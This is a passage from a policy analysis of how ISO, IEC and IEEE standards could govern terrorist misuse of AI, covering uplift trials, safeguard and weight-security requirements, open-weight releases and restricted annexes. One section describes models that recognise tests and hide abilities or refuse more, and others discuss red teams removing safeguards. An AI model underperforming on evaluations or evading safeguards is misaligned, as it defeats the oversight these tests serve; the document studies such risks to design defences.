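Active Site's planners had assumed that 18.8 percent of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4 percent with it. On that assumption, about 75 people per group was enough. But only about 6 percent completed them. With so few successes, the trial had roughly a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. This also complicates the advice from Los Alamos to choose a task that almost nobody can do without AI, because a trial shows very little if almost nobody can do the task with AI either.

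Developers cannot run a trial like this for every new model. Four frontier models came out during Active Site's trial. METR proposes running benchmarks on each model and trials about every six months, to check whether people are still interpreting the benchmarks correctly. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so letting participants use an additional model adds little to it.

Active Site's participants could switch freely between three companies' models, so the trial measured the effect of having all of them. This would be a problem for a binding standard, because even a large rise would not have shown which company's model had crossed the threshold. To test four models separately against one shared comparison group and detect a rise from 20 to 35 percent, the organisers would need five groups of 135, or 675 people, and more if they corrected for making four comparisons.

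METR's proposal also assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial later finds a problem. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this once people have downloaded it. A standard could reasonably require stronger evidence before an open-weight release, even if gathering it delays the release by months.

### Problems that a larger trial would not solve

Paskov and colleagues sort the difficulties their experts described by the kind of validity each one threatens. Construct validity means that the study measures what it is supposed to measure. Internal validity means that the AI caused the observed difference, and external validity means that the result holds for other people and settings.

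The problem the experts consider most specific to AI is that the treatment can change during the study. In a drug trial, the pill stays the same throughout. Active Site's participants received GPT-5 when it came out in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1 less than a week before the study ended. This was realistic, because an attacker would also switch to a better model, but it means the result doesn't apply to any single system. The experts suggest using fixed snapshots of models. That seems better for a rule that decides one developer's duties, even though a snapshot may be out of date by the end of a long trial.

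It is also hard to keep comparison groups free of AI as companies build it into ordinary software. Another difficulty is that participants may get less out of chatbots than terrorists who had used them for years. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training, yet 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment may be the easiest way to get help with it. But people who used the models more in the trial did not do better at growing cells, so more practice may not help.

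The experts' proposals include shared libraries of tasks, agreed conventions for comparison groups, and training that brings participants to a similar level of skill with AI. ISO and IEC are well placed to agree on these. A shared task library would let a Japanese laboratory check a result from an American one, provided the organisers could keep the sensitive items secret.

### Why a null result does not prove safety

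A trial can find no significant difference because the AI did not help or because the trial was too small to detect that it did. A rule that passed any model whose trial found no significant difference would reward developers for recruiting as few participants as possible.

Gupta and colleagues use a stricter form of the usual approach. Their rule requires a difference that is significant at 5 percent after a correction for the number of measures, and a gain of at least a tenth of the scale. Both must hold for plans that people write from scratch with the AI and for existing plans that they revise with it. The minimum gain is a good idea, because even a trivial improvement can be statistically significant in a very large trial. But the correction makes real effects harder to confirm, because with 20 measures each would have to reach 0.25 percent significance. The rule could also miss a model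 that helps beginners start from nothing but does not improve existing plans. The study found that these two effects can point in opposite directions, so a standard against terrorist misuse should treat either improvement as sufficient.

A safer standard would require the developer to show that any uplift is below the threshold. The upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, would have to be below the threshold. Active Site's results of 4 out of 77 and 5 out of 76 are consistent with anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7. The models of mid-2025 would therefore have met a limit of 10 points on this task, but not one of 2. A small trial has a wide interval, so a developer that recruited too few people would fail.

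A developer could get around this rule by setting a nearly impossible task, because both groups would fail and the interval would be narrow and close to zero. The standard should therefore exclude trials in which too few of the comparison group succeed. The rule would also be expensive for small developers, who might have to share a trial or accept the duties without running one.

The clause must also specify how to combine stages to get from the stand-in to a whole attack, because a trial may cover only some of them. Active Site, for example, left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and an attacker would have to do both. Suppose an attack has three stages, each with an independent 20 percent chance of success. The chance of completing all three is 0.8 percent. If AI raises one stage to 35 percent, the total becomes 1.4 percent, so a rise of 15 points in the trial becomes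 0.6 points for the attack. If it raises all three to 35 percent, the total is 4.3 percent. A trial of one stage can therefore exaggerate the danger as well as miss it.

Specialists distinguish uplift in a trial from risk in the world. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that its forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of Active Site's trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Before they knew the original trial's results, forecasters expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. They overestimated both the novices' performance and the effect of AI.

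### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if a question suggests that it is being tested, for example by refusing more often or giving worse answers than it would with a real user. The network's guidance tells testers to report any signs of this, but warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so, and that measuring this unstated recognition is an open research problem.

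A low score is less reliable than a high one, because a model can hide an ability but cannot fake one it lacks. A high score can still be wrong if the model cheated, for instance by finding the answers online. The guidance therefore recommends reading the transcripts and cutting off internet access where the test does not need it.

Human trials offer some protection against models that do worse when they recognise a test, because a confused novice's questions look much like an ordinary student's. For benchmarks, a standard could require testers to ask the same questions in two forms, once as an obvious exam and once within a realistic conversation. If the model did much worse on the exam, its low score should not count as evidence of safety. Similar scores would be only mildly reassuring, because the model might have recognised both as tests.

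### Reporting, and a specimen test clause

A government that relies on a test needs to know how the testers carried it out. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, which they developed with 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. It asks a developer to state, among other things:

- which threat the test is relevant to, and which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out
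- the number and type of questions, and how graders scored the answers
- the exact version of the model and the safeguards active during the test
- the uncertainty in the score and the number of runs
- how well people did on the same test, or why no such comparison was possible
- how much time the company allowed for studying the results before release

Developers can give sensitive details to an independent body instead of publishing them. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so an accurate account of a bad test would satisfy it. A standard still could and should adopt most of STREAM unchanged, because companies have not reported fully voluntarily. Gupta and colleagues note that STREAM's assessment found no model report that met all of its criteria.

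The US draft guidance NIST SP 2400-801 is the document most likely to fill the gap on human studies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened the first draft for comment on 24 November 2026, with a deadline of 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies now use for AI. National bodies in ISO and IEC would do well to comment, since an American text on uplift could easily become the first draft of an international one.

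A test clause that draws on all this might read as follows. As before, the figures are only illustrations.

> The developer shall test each new model, with its safeguards off, on the current benchmarks and through expert red teaming. If the model matches or exceeds the median expert's score on a benchmark, or the red team obtains materially useful help with a listed task, the developer shall treat the model as having a terrorism-enabling capability unless an uplift trial shows otherwise. A trial shows otherwise only if the upper end of its 95 percent confidence interval, after allowance for the stages it did not test, is below the threshold in the scope clause. The testers shall register the task, participants, baseline tools, model version, elicitation effort and scoring before the trial begins. A trial does not count if fewer than 5 percent of the comparison group complete the task, if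 the trial ended more than 12 months ago, or if the model being assessed scores materially higher on the benchmarks than the models in the trial.

Under this clause, most leading models would be presumed to have the capability, because they already beat experts on biology benchmarks. Active Site's trial would have narrowly met the 5 percent condition, but it could not exempt them because it ended more than a year ago. Some developers would object that the clause presumes danger without proof, and it would place a real burden on developers of harmless models. The alternative is to presume safety for the months or years that a trial takes, while anyone can use the model. The size of the burden depends on what the developer has to do once a model is presumed to have the capability.

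## Specifying what a developer must do above the threshold

Above the threshold, a standard can impose prescriptive requirements, which name the safeguards a developer must install, or performance requirements, which set a result and let the developer choose how to reach it. The difference matters because nobody knows yet which safeguards work best.

### Prescribing measures or results

A prescriptive clause might read as follows.

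> The developer shall pass every request and every answer through a separate filter trained to recognise help with the listed tasks. It shall keep the model's weights (its trained parameters) encrypted in storage and require two forms of identification from anyone who opens them.

An inspector can check most of these requirements in a few days, and a small company knows what it has to buy. But a developer whose filter works poorly would still conform, and the clause would favour the techniques of 2026 until the committee revised it.

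A performance clause would test the outcome.

> With the safeguards on, the system shall not give materially useful help with any listed task to five experts, independent of the developer, who spend 200 hours trying to obtain it. It shall also give useful answers to at least 95 percent of the harmless questions in the current reference set.

The second sentence stops a developer from passing by refusing every question about biology. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that measures the same balance. It combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. A terrorism standard should instead require a developer to pass each listed task separately, because a combined score could hide a weakness like the one on improvised chemical weapons in the chatbot test reported in July.

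The main difficulty with performance clauses is measurement. In January 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute called safeguards "often brittle" and knew of few ways to judge whether they were adequate in real conditions. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* also finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or how they should strengthen as models improve.

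Even a precise limit on how often attempts succeed can mislead, because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a standard allowed at most 1 percent of attempts to get past the safeguards. If testers made 300 attempts and all failed, they could be about 95 percent confident that the developer met the limit, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. But at a rate of 1 percent, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. If the developer closed the account after ten suspicious attempts, the chance would fall to about 10 percent. The standard should therefore set the required result for a persistent attacker, with monitoring switched on.

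The two approaches can also be combined, as the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) does for security. Its Safety and Security chapter pairs each objective with a listed measure. To prevent unauthorised copying, for example, a company controls access to every device that stores weights and sets up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices. A company may use another measure that achieves the same objective, but must justify the choice to the EU's AI Office. A terrorism standard could use this structure for all its duties, as long as installing the listed measure did not excuse a developer from the performance test. Signatories of the code may be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions, so a good ISO text could also be useful in Europe.

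### Refusals, filters and vetted access

The EU code is much looser about safeguards against misuse. It gives examples, including cleaning the training data, filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users, but doesn't require companies to adopt any particular one. Their safeguards must be appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which amounts to a performance requirement with no numerical threshold.

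Some evidence suggests that developers can meet stricter duties. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and that they proved feasible. These safeguards are a stricter tier that includes filters to block help with biological weapons. Some other companies have built similar filters. Anthropic is judging its own work, and a small developer might find the same filters expensive, but a committee could reasonably require large companies to use them now.

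Filters also block legitimate scientists. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's most capable model did not offer protein design and some other biological research abilities to general users. A standard could require developers to give such abilities to vetted researchers. METR's sample framework suggests "know your customer" checks, like those banks use, before anyone gets access to a model's advanced cyberattack abilities.

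Vetting tends to favour people at famous institutions. To limit this, the standard could require developers to publish their criteria, decide within a fixed time and hear appeals. Developers should keep monitoring users after vetting them, because the scientist whom the FBI held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters would have passed most checks.

### Protecting the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum essay, argues that theft is a much larger problem than misuse through the developer's own service, and that companies are much less prepared for it. The known terrorist cases suggest otherwise, since they involve ordinary chatbots. But a thief could publish the weights, making them available to groups that could never have stolen them.

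Signatories of the EU code must name the attackers they intend to keep out, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The listed measures include a register of every device that holds unreleased weights, background checks on staff who might get access to them, and a review at least every six months of who is authorised to use them. The code exempts any model less capable than at least one model whose weights the public can already download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing it. A terrorism standard should compare models on the tasks it lists, because a model that is weaker in general could still be stronger in chemistry.

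RAND, an American research organisation, has defined security levels for model weights that a standard could cite. METR's sample requires the third level, which is meant to stop most malicious attackers, before a company develops a model that reaches the cyber tier. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's policy of February 2026 treats the fourth level as a recommendation for the whole industry. The company did not lower its existing protections, but it argued that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. That is a good argument for a binding standard, which would apply to competitors too.

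### Monitoring and incident reports

After release, signatories of the EU code must monitor how their models behave and what effects they have. Suggested methods include user reports, privacy-preserving logs and checks of public forums. Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe.

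The code's deadlines for a first report on a serious incident depend on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties

The time allowed for reporting an incident starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

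These deadlines suit accidents better than terrorism. After an attack that killed people, ten days is a long time if accomplices are still free. If a user spends a month seeking help with a weapon and then gives up, none of the deadlines apply. A terrorism standard should require developers to report credible attempts, probably within two days. It should also require a person to review each case before the developer reports it, because otherwise police would receive harmless questions from novelists and chemistry students.

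In a survey described in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 70 to 91 percent of the experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that incident reporting and sharing security information would be effective.

### Delaying or withholding a release

Under the EU code, a company may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and assess the risks again. The code lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk. A terrorism standard could instead prohibit developers from releasing a system that fails the performance test.

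A developer that delays general release can still give some users access to the model. Under staged access, which the code lists as an option, the developer starts with vetted users and admits more as monitoring gives it confidence. Hospitals and network defenders could then benefit while testing continues.

A company can easily abandon a voluntary promise to stop. GovAI reports that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urged the company to restore it. A company that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals, so the duty to stop needs legal force more than any of the others.

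### What developers have promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of companies' own commitments. It scores the frameworks that 12 companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (an exemplary commitment). Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

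Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent. Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best commitment any company made on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

| Area | Median | Best company | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
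| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The detailed scores are more useful to a drafter. Amazon scored 74 percent for its measures to protect weights, while xAI and Naver scored zero. No company scored above 10 percent for measurable safeguard thresholds, such as a maximum success rate for attempts. Four companies shared the top score of 50 percent for commitments to halt development, but their commitments had gaps or hedges. A committee could therefore borrow much of its text on security and governance, but it would have to write the performance thresholds itself.

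The low scores partly reflect demanding criteria, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They judged published documents, so a company with good but undocumented practices would score badly, and one that broke its promises could score well. They also checked whether a commitment existed, not whether it was well designed. SaferAI, where they worked, had helped G42 write the framework that came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that they assessed.

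The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 assessment is more recent but covers a different set of nine companies. For safety frameworks, the institute gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. It also asked Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain how effective such frameworks are, and cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

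### Open-weight models

Several of these duties lose their effect once a developer publishes a model's weights.

| Safeguard | On the developer's servers | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Reduces what the model knows | Still helps, though users can add knowledge |
| Training the model to refuse | Stops much casual misuse | Skilled users can undo it |
| Filters and vetted access | The developer controls them | Whoever runs the model decides |
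| Monitoring | The developer can see requests | The developer cannot see private use |
| Withdrawal | Possible at any time | Copies remain in circulation |

The case for openness is strong. Scientists can examine an open-weight model closely and repeat an experiment on the same version years later. A hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company. Countries without a leading developer can adapt it to their languages, and no foreign supplier or government can switch it off. Open models also give customers an alternative to a few large companies. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department recommended that the government monitor the risks of open-weight models but not restrict the models for the time being.

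These benefits justify leaving the great majority of open models alone. The case is weaker for a model that would substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, because a version without that ability would provide much of the same benefit, and the developer could not undo a mistaken release.

The decision therefore has to come before release. The EU code already calls for safeguards that withstand attempts to retrain the model, given how the company will distribute it. It also mentions keeping the weights private at first as one form of staged access, but a terrorism standard could go further than the code does.

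> Before publishing the weights, the developer shall offer the system on its own servers for at least six months. The developer shall then show that the system stays below the threshold in the scope clause after an independent team has spent three months trying to remove its safeguards and restore dangerous capabilities.

This would in effect forbid the open release of any model with a terrorism-enabling capability, unless the developer removed the capability itself. Under the specimen test clause, most leading models are presumed to have such a capability, so supporters of openness would have good reason to object. The committee could partly answer this objection by applying the stricter rule only to weapons that could kill more than 1,000 people, and by helping small developers pay for the tests.

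Enforcement would be hard if a developer were anonymous or in a country that ignored the standard. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that platforms hosting models adopt terms of service that prohibit misuse and report evidence of it. A standard could also require platforms to see the test results before they host a powerful model. Copies would still circulate elsewhere, but fewer people would find them.

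### Controls outside the model

An attacker who gets good advice from an AI model still needs materials. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that existing controls on physical materials may matter substantially more to real-world risk than the model does. ISO 20688-2 recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, which applies to customers regardless of which chatbot they used, including a stolen or open-weight one.

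Suppose that 100 groups attempt a biological attack, each with a 1 percent chance of success without AI and 5 percent with it. If all of them use AI, the expected number of successes is 5. If one developer, whose model 40 of the groups use, installs perfect safeguards and half of those 40 switch to another model, the expected number falls only to 4.2. Without those safeguards, screening that stopped half of all the groups from getting an essential material would reduce it to 2.5. If every developer had perfect safeguards, it would be 1 even without screening. Outside controls are therefore most valuable while some AI models still lack effective safeguards.

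Supporters of outside controls argue that these controls also give more protection for the money. A DNA supplier checks only orders for DNA, whereas an AI developer has to filter an enormous number of requests, nearly all of them harmless. This argument is plausible but hard to verify, because a fair comparison would have to include the time researchers lose to each system and the attacks each one misses.

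According to Owens, RAND's August 2026 report proposes nine measures that reinforce one another, including limits on access to dangerous information and materials, detection of misuse, and public health preparations that make an attack less attractive. Steph Guerra, its lead author, suggested tiered access to the biological data most open to misuse. Owens points out that such restrictions could slow science.

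A standard for AI developers cannot regulate DNA suppliers, but it could require developers to restrict any system that can place orders by itself to suppliers that screen customers and sequences. DNA screening would do nothing about AI help with cyberattacks, planning a shooting or crossing a trench, and controls on chemicals are less effective against bombs made from common products. Safeguards on the AI system matter more for those kinds of help, which include most of the documented cases.

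## Keeping dangerous details out of a public document

Terrorists could read a standard on terrorist misuse of AI, because anyone can buy an ISO, IEC or IEEE standard, and a law that makes one compulsory normally has to be public as well. Attackers might learn from a precise standard which AI abilities matter most and what testers look for. A vague standard would be safe to publish but hard to enforce. If a clause only required developers to "test for dangerous capabilities", a company could run an easy test and truthfully say it had complied.

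### What a standard could give away

An information hazard is a risk that true information will cause harm if it spreads. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term, pointed out that the hazard can come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a dangerous pathogen, or from drawing attention to something people could already have found. A test question about a weapon might contain hazardous data, while a ranked list of worrying AI abilities would mainly direct attention.

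A well-known example of the attention problem is a 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who went on to lead al-Qaeda. In the memo, which a journalist later found on a computer from Kabul, he wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. The head of MI5 now discusses such weapons in public speeches, so attackers would learn little from a standard that named only the broad category. They would learn more from one that named the step at which novices usually fail.

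Numbers can be sensitive too, depending on where they come from. The reference attacker's budget and deadline in the specimen scope clause are harmless because they are invented. If a committee took its figures from intelligence about how much money and time an attack really takes, publishing them could show a terrorist group how close it was to being able to carry one out.

But outside experts cannot find mistakes in a test they cannot see. Cryptographers have long held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Drafters can apply the same idea to AI by publishing a test's method and keeping only the questions secret.

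### A public method with secret questions

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already tests laboratories this way. It sends them samples without telling them which chemicals the samples contain, then scores their reports under published rules. Laboratories must keep scoring well to stay on the list of those that may analyse samples from inspections.

An AI standard could set the number of questions, their general subjects and difficulty, how experts check the answers, and the score at which a developer's duties begin. A government institute or another trusted body would write and keep the questions.

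The questions would not stay secret for long if testers sent them to a model on the developer's servers. Suppose each test draws 100 questions at random from a bank of 1,000. After five tests, a developer that recorded everything would have seen about 41 percent of the bank (1 − 0.9⁵), and after ten tests about 65 percent. It could then train its next model to fail those questions. The keeper of the bank would have to replace questions regularly or run the tests on its own computers. To run them there, it would need a copy of the model's weights from the developer, which would give thieves another place to steal them.

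Developers also need a private way to challenge a bad question. The standard could provide for a small panel of experts with security clearance, including one the developer chooses.

### A restricted annex

Some requirements are themselves sensitive, and governments put these in texts that only authorised people may read. The clearest precedent is explosives detectors at airports. The EU's public regulation on aviation security requires the machines to raise an alarm for certain quantities of explosive, but the quantities are in a separate decision that the European Commission addressed to the member states and did not publish. National authorities share the relevant parts with manufacturers and laboratories that need them. The European Civil Aviation Conference, an intergovernmental body, publishes the names of machines that have passed, so an airport can buy one without knowing the quantities.

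American rules similarly treat performance specifications, test objects and test procedures for these detectors as sensitive security information, which people may access only if they need it for their work.

Restricting access to details suits detectors because few companies make them and governments approve the ones airports use. Few companies make the most capable AI models, so a restricted annex for those developers looks feasible. It could describe the warning signs monitoring systems should look for, or the approaches a red team must try. Sharing it with every small developer would be much riskier. If each organisation that holds the annex has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it each year, the annual chance of at least one leak is 18 percent with 20 holders and 87 percent with 200.

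Secrecy can also hide failure. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had smuggled banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests, which the public learned only through a leak. An AI standard should therefore require testers to publish whether a system passed, even when they cannot publish the reasons.

### Official lists and local threat assessments

A standard can refer to a list that a government keeps instead of describing a danger itself, as the British guidance on synthetic DNA does. The EU's regulation on explosives precursors, for example, lists the chemicals that shops may not sell to the general public. A government can change its list without waiting for an ISO committee.

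Lists like these are public, which is acceptable because a chemical's name reveals little about how to misuse it. A detailed list of dangerous AI tasks would reveal more, so the government might have to restrict access to it. ISO's drafting policy bars committees from requiring compliance with a particular law, so the standard would have to refer generally to "the list issued by the competent authority", and each country's law would specify which list applies. To stop a government from adding political subjects, the standard could recognise only entries that fall under its own closed list of tasks.

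Nuclear security follows a different model, in which the international text explains how to define the threat and each state defines its own. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends that states use a design basis threat for their most sensitive material and facilities. This describes the numbers, equipment and skills of the insiders and outside attackers that a site's protection must withstand. Nilsson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework*, explains that several national organisations normally contribute to it, drawing on national and local assessments. Nilsson, who ran the IAEA's nuclear security office from 2002 to 2011, adds that technical details of a site's protection must stay confidential, although the right people need access to them.

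Public US regulations describe the country's design basis threat in general terms, as a violent assault by a well-trained group, possibly with inside help. Restricted guidance gives plant operators the details.

A standard for AI could do the same by explaining how an authority should derive the reference attacker from past cases, intelligence and the price of equipment, and how often it should review the result. Rival states could all follow this method without showing one another their intelligence. But they might reach very different results. If one country assumed three novices with 20,000 dollars and another assumed a trained chemist with 200,000, the same model could be in scope in only one of them. Poorer countries may also not gather enough intelligence to do this work properly. The public standard should include a default attacker for them, which could also serve as a minimum for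 everyone else.

Nilsson warns that false data could compromise a threat assessment. A government that wanted to help its own AI industry could also compromise one without false data, by assuming a weak attacker. The default would limit how weak an attacker it could assume.

### Binding people to texts they cannot read

In September 2005, security staff ordered Gottfried Heinrich off a plane in Vienna because he had tennis rackets in his hand luggage. The EU's updated list of banned articles was in an annex to a regulation, but the EU had never published the annex. In *Heinrich* (C-345/06), the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that the annex had no binding force in so far as it imposed obligations on individuals, because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. The EU now generally publishes the aviation-security measures that directly affect passengers and shares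 the sensitive ones only with authorities and companies.

An American court was more tolerant of secrecy. John Gilmore refused to show identification at an airport and challenged the unpublished government directive behind the request. A federal appeals court read the directive in private and rejected his challenge in 2006, partly because airline staff had told him what he had to do.

An EU directive limits tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide from cigarettes and requires laboratories to measure them by ISO methods. The text of those methods was on sale rather than secret, but the EU never printed it in its Official Journal. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking thought the measurements were too low, because smokers cover part of the filter when they hold a cigarette. In its first ruling, *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (C-160/20, 2022), the Court confirmed that the directive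 "refers in mandatory terms" to the ISO methods, according to the press release reprinted in Debrecen Sun's *Filter cigarettes*. Agence Europe reported that the method was valid and enforceable against manufacturers. These companies could get the text through national standards bodies, but the Court did not let the unpublished methods bind the general public.

A court in Rotterdam then decided that the methods did not bind the foundation, and the authorities and tobacco companies appealed. The case went back to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on 21 April 2026 (C-155/24). By then everyone involved had read the standards. The operative part of the judgment, *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026), prevents people who have had access to the official text from demanding other methods merely because the EU did not publish it. It also requires access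 to the standards to be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". The court's press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), adds that the EU must pay for this free access, especially where someone owns the rights to the standards.

The Court of Justice of the European Union had already considered free access in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024), a case about harmonised standards. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply with EU law. In 2018 two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for standards on toy safety, and it refused. *The European harmonised technical standards on the safety of toys* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) reports that the Court annulled the refusal, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because the standards form part of EU law. Toy makers are formally free to show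 compliance in other ways, but the Court considered that this can be "difficult, or even impossible" in practice (Verfassungsblog, 2024).

These rulings do not force the EU to publish instructions that would help a terrorist. The toy case concerned the exception for commercial interests in the EU's regulation on access to documents, which applies only if no overriding public interest favours disclosure. The exception for public security has no such override, so the Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security. Together with *Heinrich*, this means that the EU can keep a dangerous annex secret but probably cannot enforce it against people who have never been able to read it.

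A regulator might try to bind AI developers by giving each of them the annex, relying on the April ruling about people who have had access. That would be risky because the same ruling calls for general access, which a restricted annex cannot provide. It would be better to set the duty in public law and give each developer the sensitive details of how to meet it in an individual decision, which under the EU treaties takes effect when the developer receives it. Secret test questions are safer still because, like exam questions, they impose no duty of their own, though no court appears to have ruled on this for AI.

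The main weakness of an individual decision is that outsiders could not check whether a developer complied with it. The April ruling supports this concern, because it held that the Dutch foundation must be able to verify cigarette emissions. A law on AI could let a judge and an independent expert read the decision when someone challenges a release. This would allow less outside scrutiny than the foundation got, but more than passengers have over airport detectors.

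### Copyright and the ISO and IEC lawsuit

Standards bodies also want to limit access for commercial reasons, since they own the copyright in their texts and depend partly on selling them. The journal article *Is it really all about the money* expects the toy ruling to have profound consequences for European standards organisations because sales help finance their work. Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024) reports that lawyers for the two non-profits predicted "a full reset" of the European system. The European standards bodies replied that their copyright was intact. Two of them, CEN and CENELEC (2026), took the same view of the April ruling, noting that the Court did not decide whether copyright exists.

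According to *Uncertainty in standardisation*, an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade, the Commission concluded from the toy ruling that it must give the public free access to all harmonised standards, including those based on international standards, without compensating the organisations that wrote them. On 6 December 2024, ISO and IEC asked the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision to release their standards (T-631/24). As of December 2026, no judgment or order appears to be public.

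ISO and IEC mainly argue, in *International Electrotechnical Commission and ISO v Commission* (General Court of the European Union, 2025), that the toy ruling covered only European harmonised standards and that the Commission never weighed the interests at stake for international ones. They also say that the Commission did not consult them, deprived them of their property without fair compensation and damaged the EU's international relations, since World Trade Organization rules rely on their standards. Finally, they object that the Commission decided to release the texts to anyone who asked, even people not subject to EU law.

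The April ruling weakens the main argument, because it concerned ISO standards directly and required free access to them. However, the directive made those standards compulsory, and the General Court could treat voluntary ones differently. The ruling's section on costs helps ISO and IEC, since they can now argue that the EU has to pay. Whatever the outcome, a committee working on terrorism should assume that attackers anywhere have free access to any standard that EU law cites.

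Getting access to standards can be slow. On 27 August 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened a case about the Commission's failure to decide on a request for ISO standards in Spanish (European Ombudsman, *The failure of the European Commission to take a final decision*, 2026). The Commission has also proposed replacing the EU's regulation on standardisation. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists access to harmonised standards among the problems that prompted the proposal, which includes new transparency requirements.

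The pressure for openness also applies to drafting. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request of 27 November for more openness about how organisations write the EU's AI standards. Openness is reasonable for most of the subject, because companies could otherwise settle questions about discrimination in private. But a committee that also handled material about weapons would need to keep that material clearly separate, or it would have to either publish dangerous details or withhold the whole text.

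### Obstacles inside ISO, IEC and IEEE

ISO, IEC and IEEE are badly suited to keeping secrets. A draft that reaches SC 42 goes to each member's national committee, so hundreds of people may soon have it. Drafts at the enquiry stage are usually on sale, and so are IEEE drafts during public review. None of the three has a security clearance system or checks who buys its standards.

A standard can make another document part of its requirements by citing it as a normative reference, but ISO and IEC's drafting rules have long barred such references to documents the public cannot obtain. An ISO standard therefore could not simply require developers to follow a secret annex, but it could require them to meet conditions the competent authority gives them, and leave the rest to the law.

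The hardest obstacle is that ISO's members include rival states, among them the United States, China, Russia and Iran, and no government would give its assessment of biological threats to all the others. Sharing it with only some members would be hard to reconcile with rules that let every national body vote on the finished text. Hennessy and Mügge note in *European standardization in flux* that AI standards bear directly on geopolitical competition, which makes trust even less likely.

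Putting dangerous details in a restricted annex also adds legal risk under export controls. Under American rules, telling a foreign engineer about controlled technology can count as an export, even inside the United States. The rules generally do not cover information that anyone can obtain without restriction, so companies can discuss most open standards freely. A restricted annex would not have that exemption. After the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, some American companies held back in standards meetings where Huawei took part. The Commerce Department allowed certain exchanges with Huawei in 2020 and widened the permission in 2022 and 2024. But the permission mostly covers lightly controlled technology and would probably not extend to know-how about chemical or biological weapons.

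It therefore seems best to keep sensitive material out of the standards bodies altogether. Their committees could write the public method, and national authorities could prepare the questions and threat assessments it requires. Allied governments could share these through the international network of AI institutes. China, which is outside the network, could build its own bank of questions to the same public specification. To check that the two banks were equally difficult, both sides could test the same models on a shared set of harmless questions and on their own secret ones, then compare only the scores.

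### A possible division

For the specimen clauses on scope, tests and safeguards, the division might look like this.

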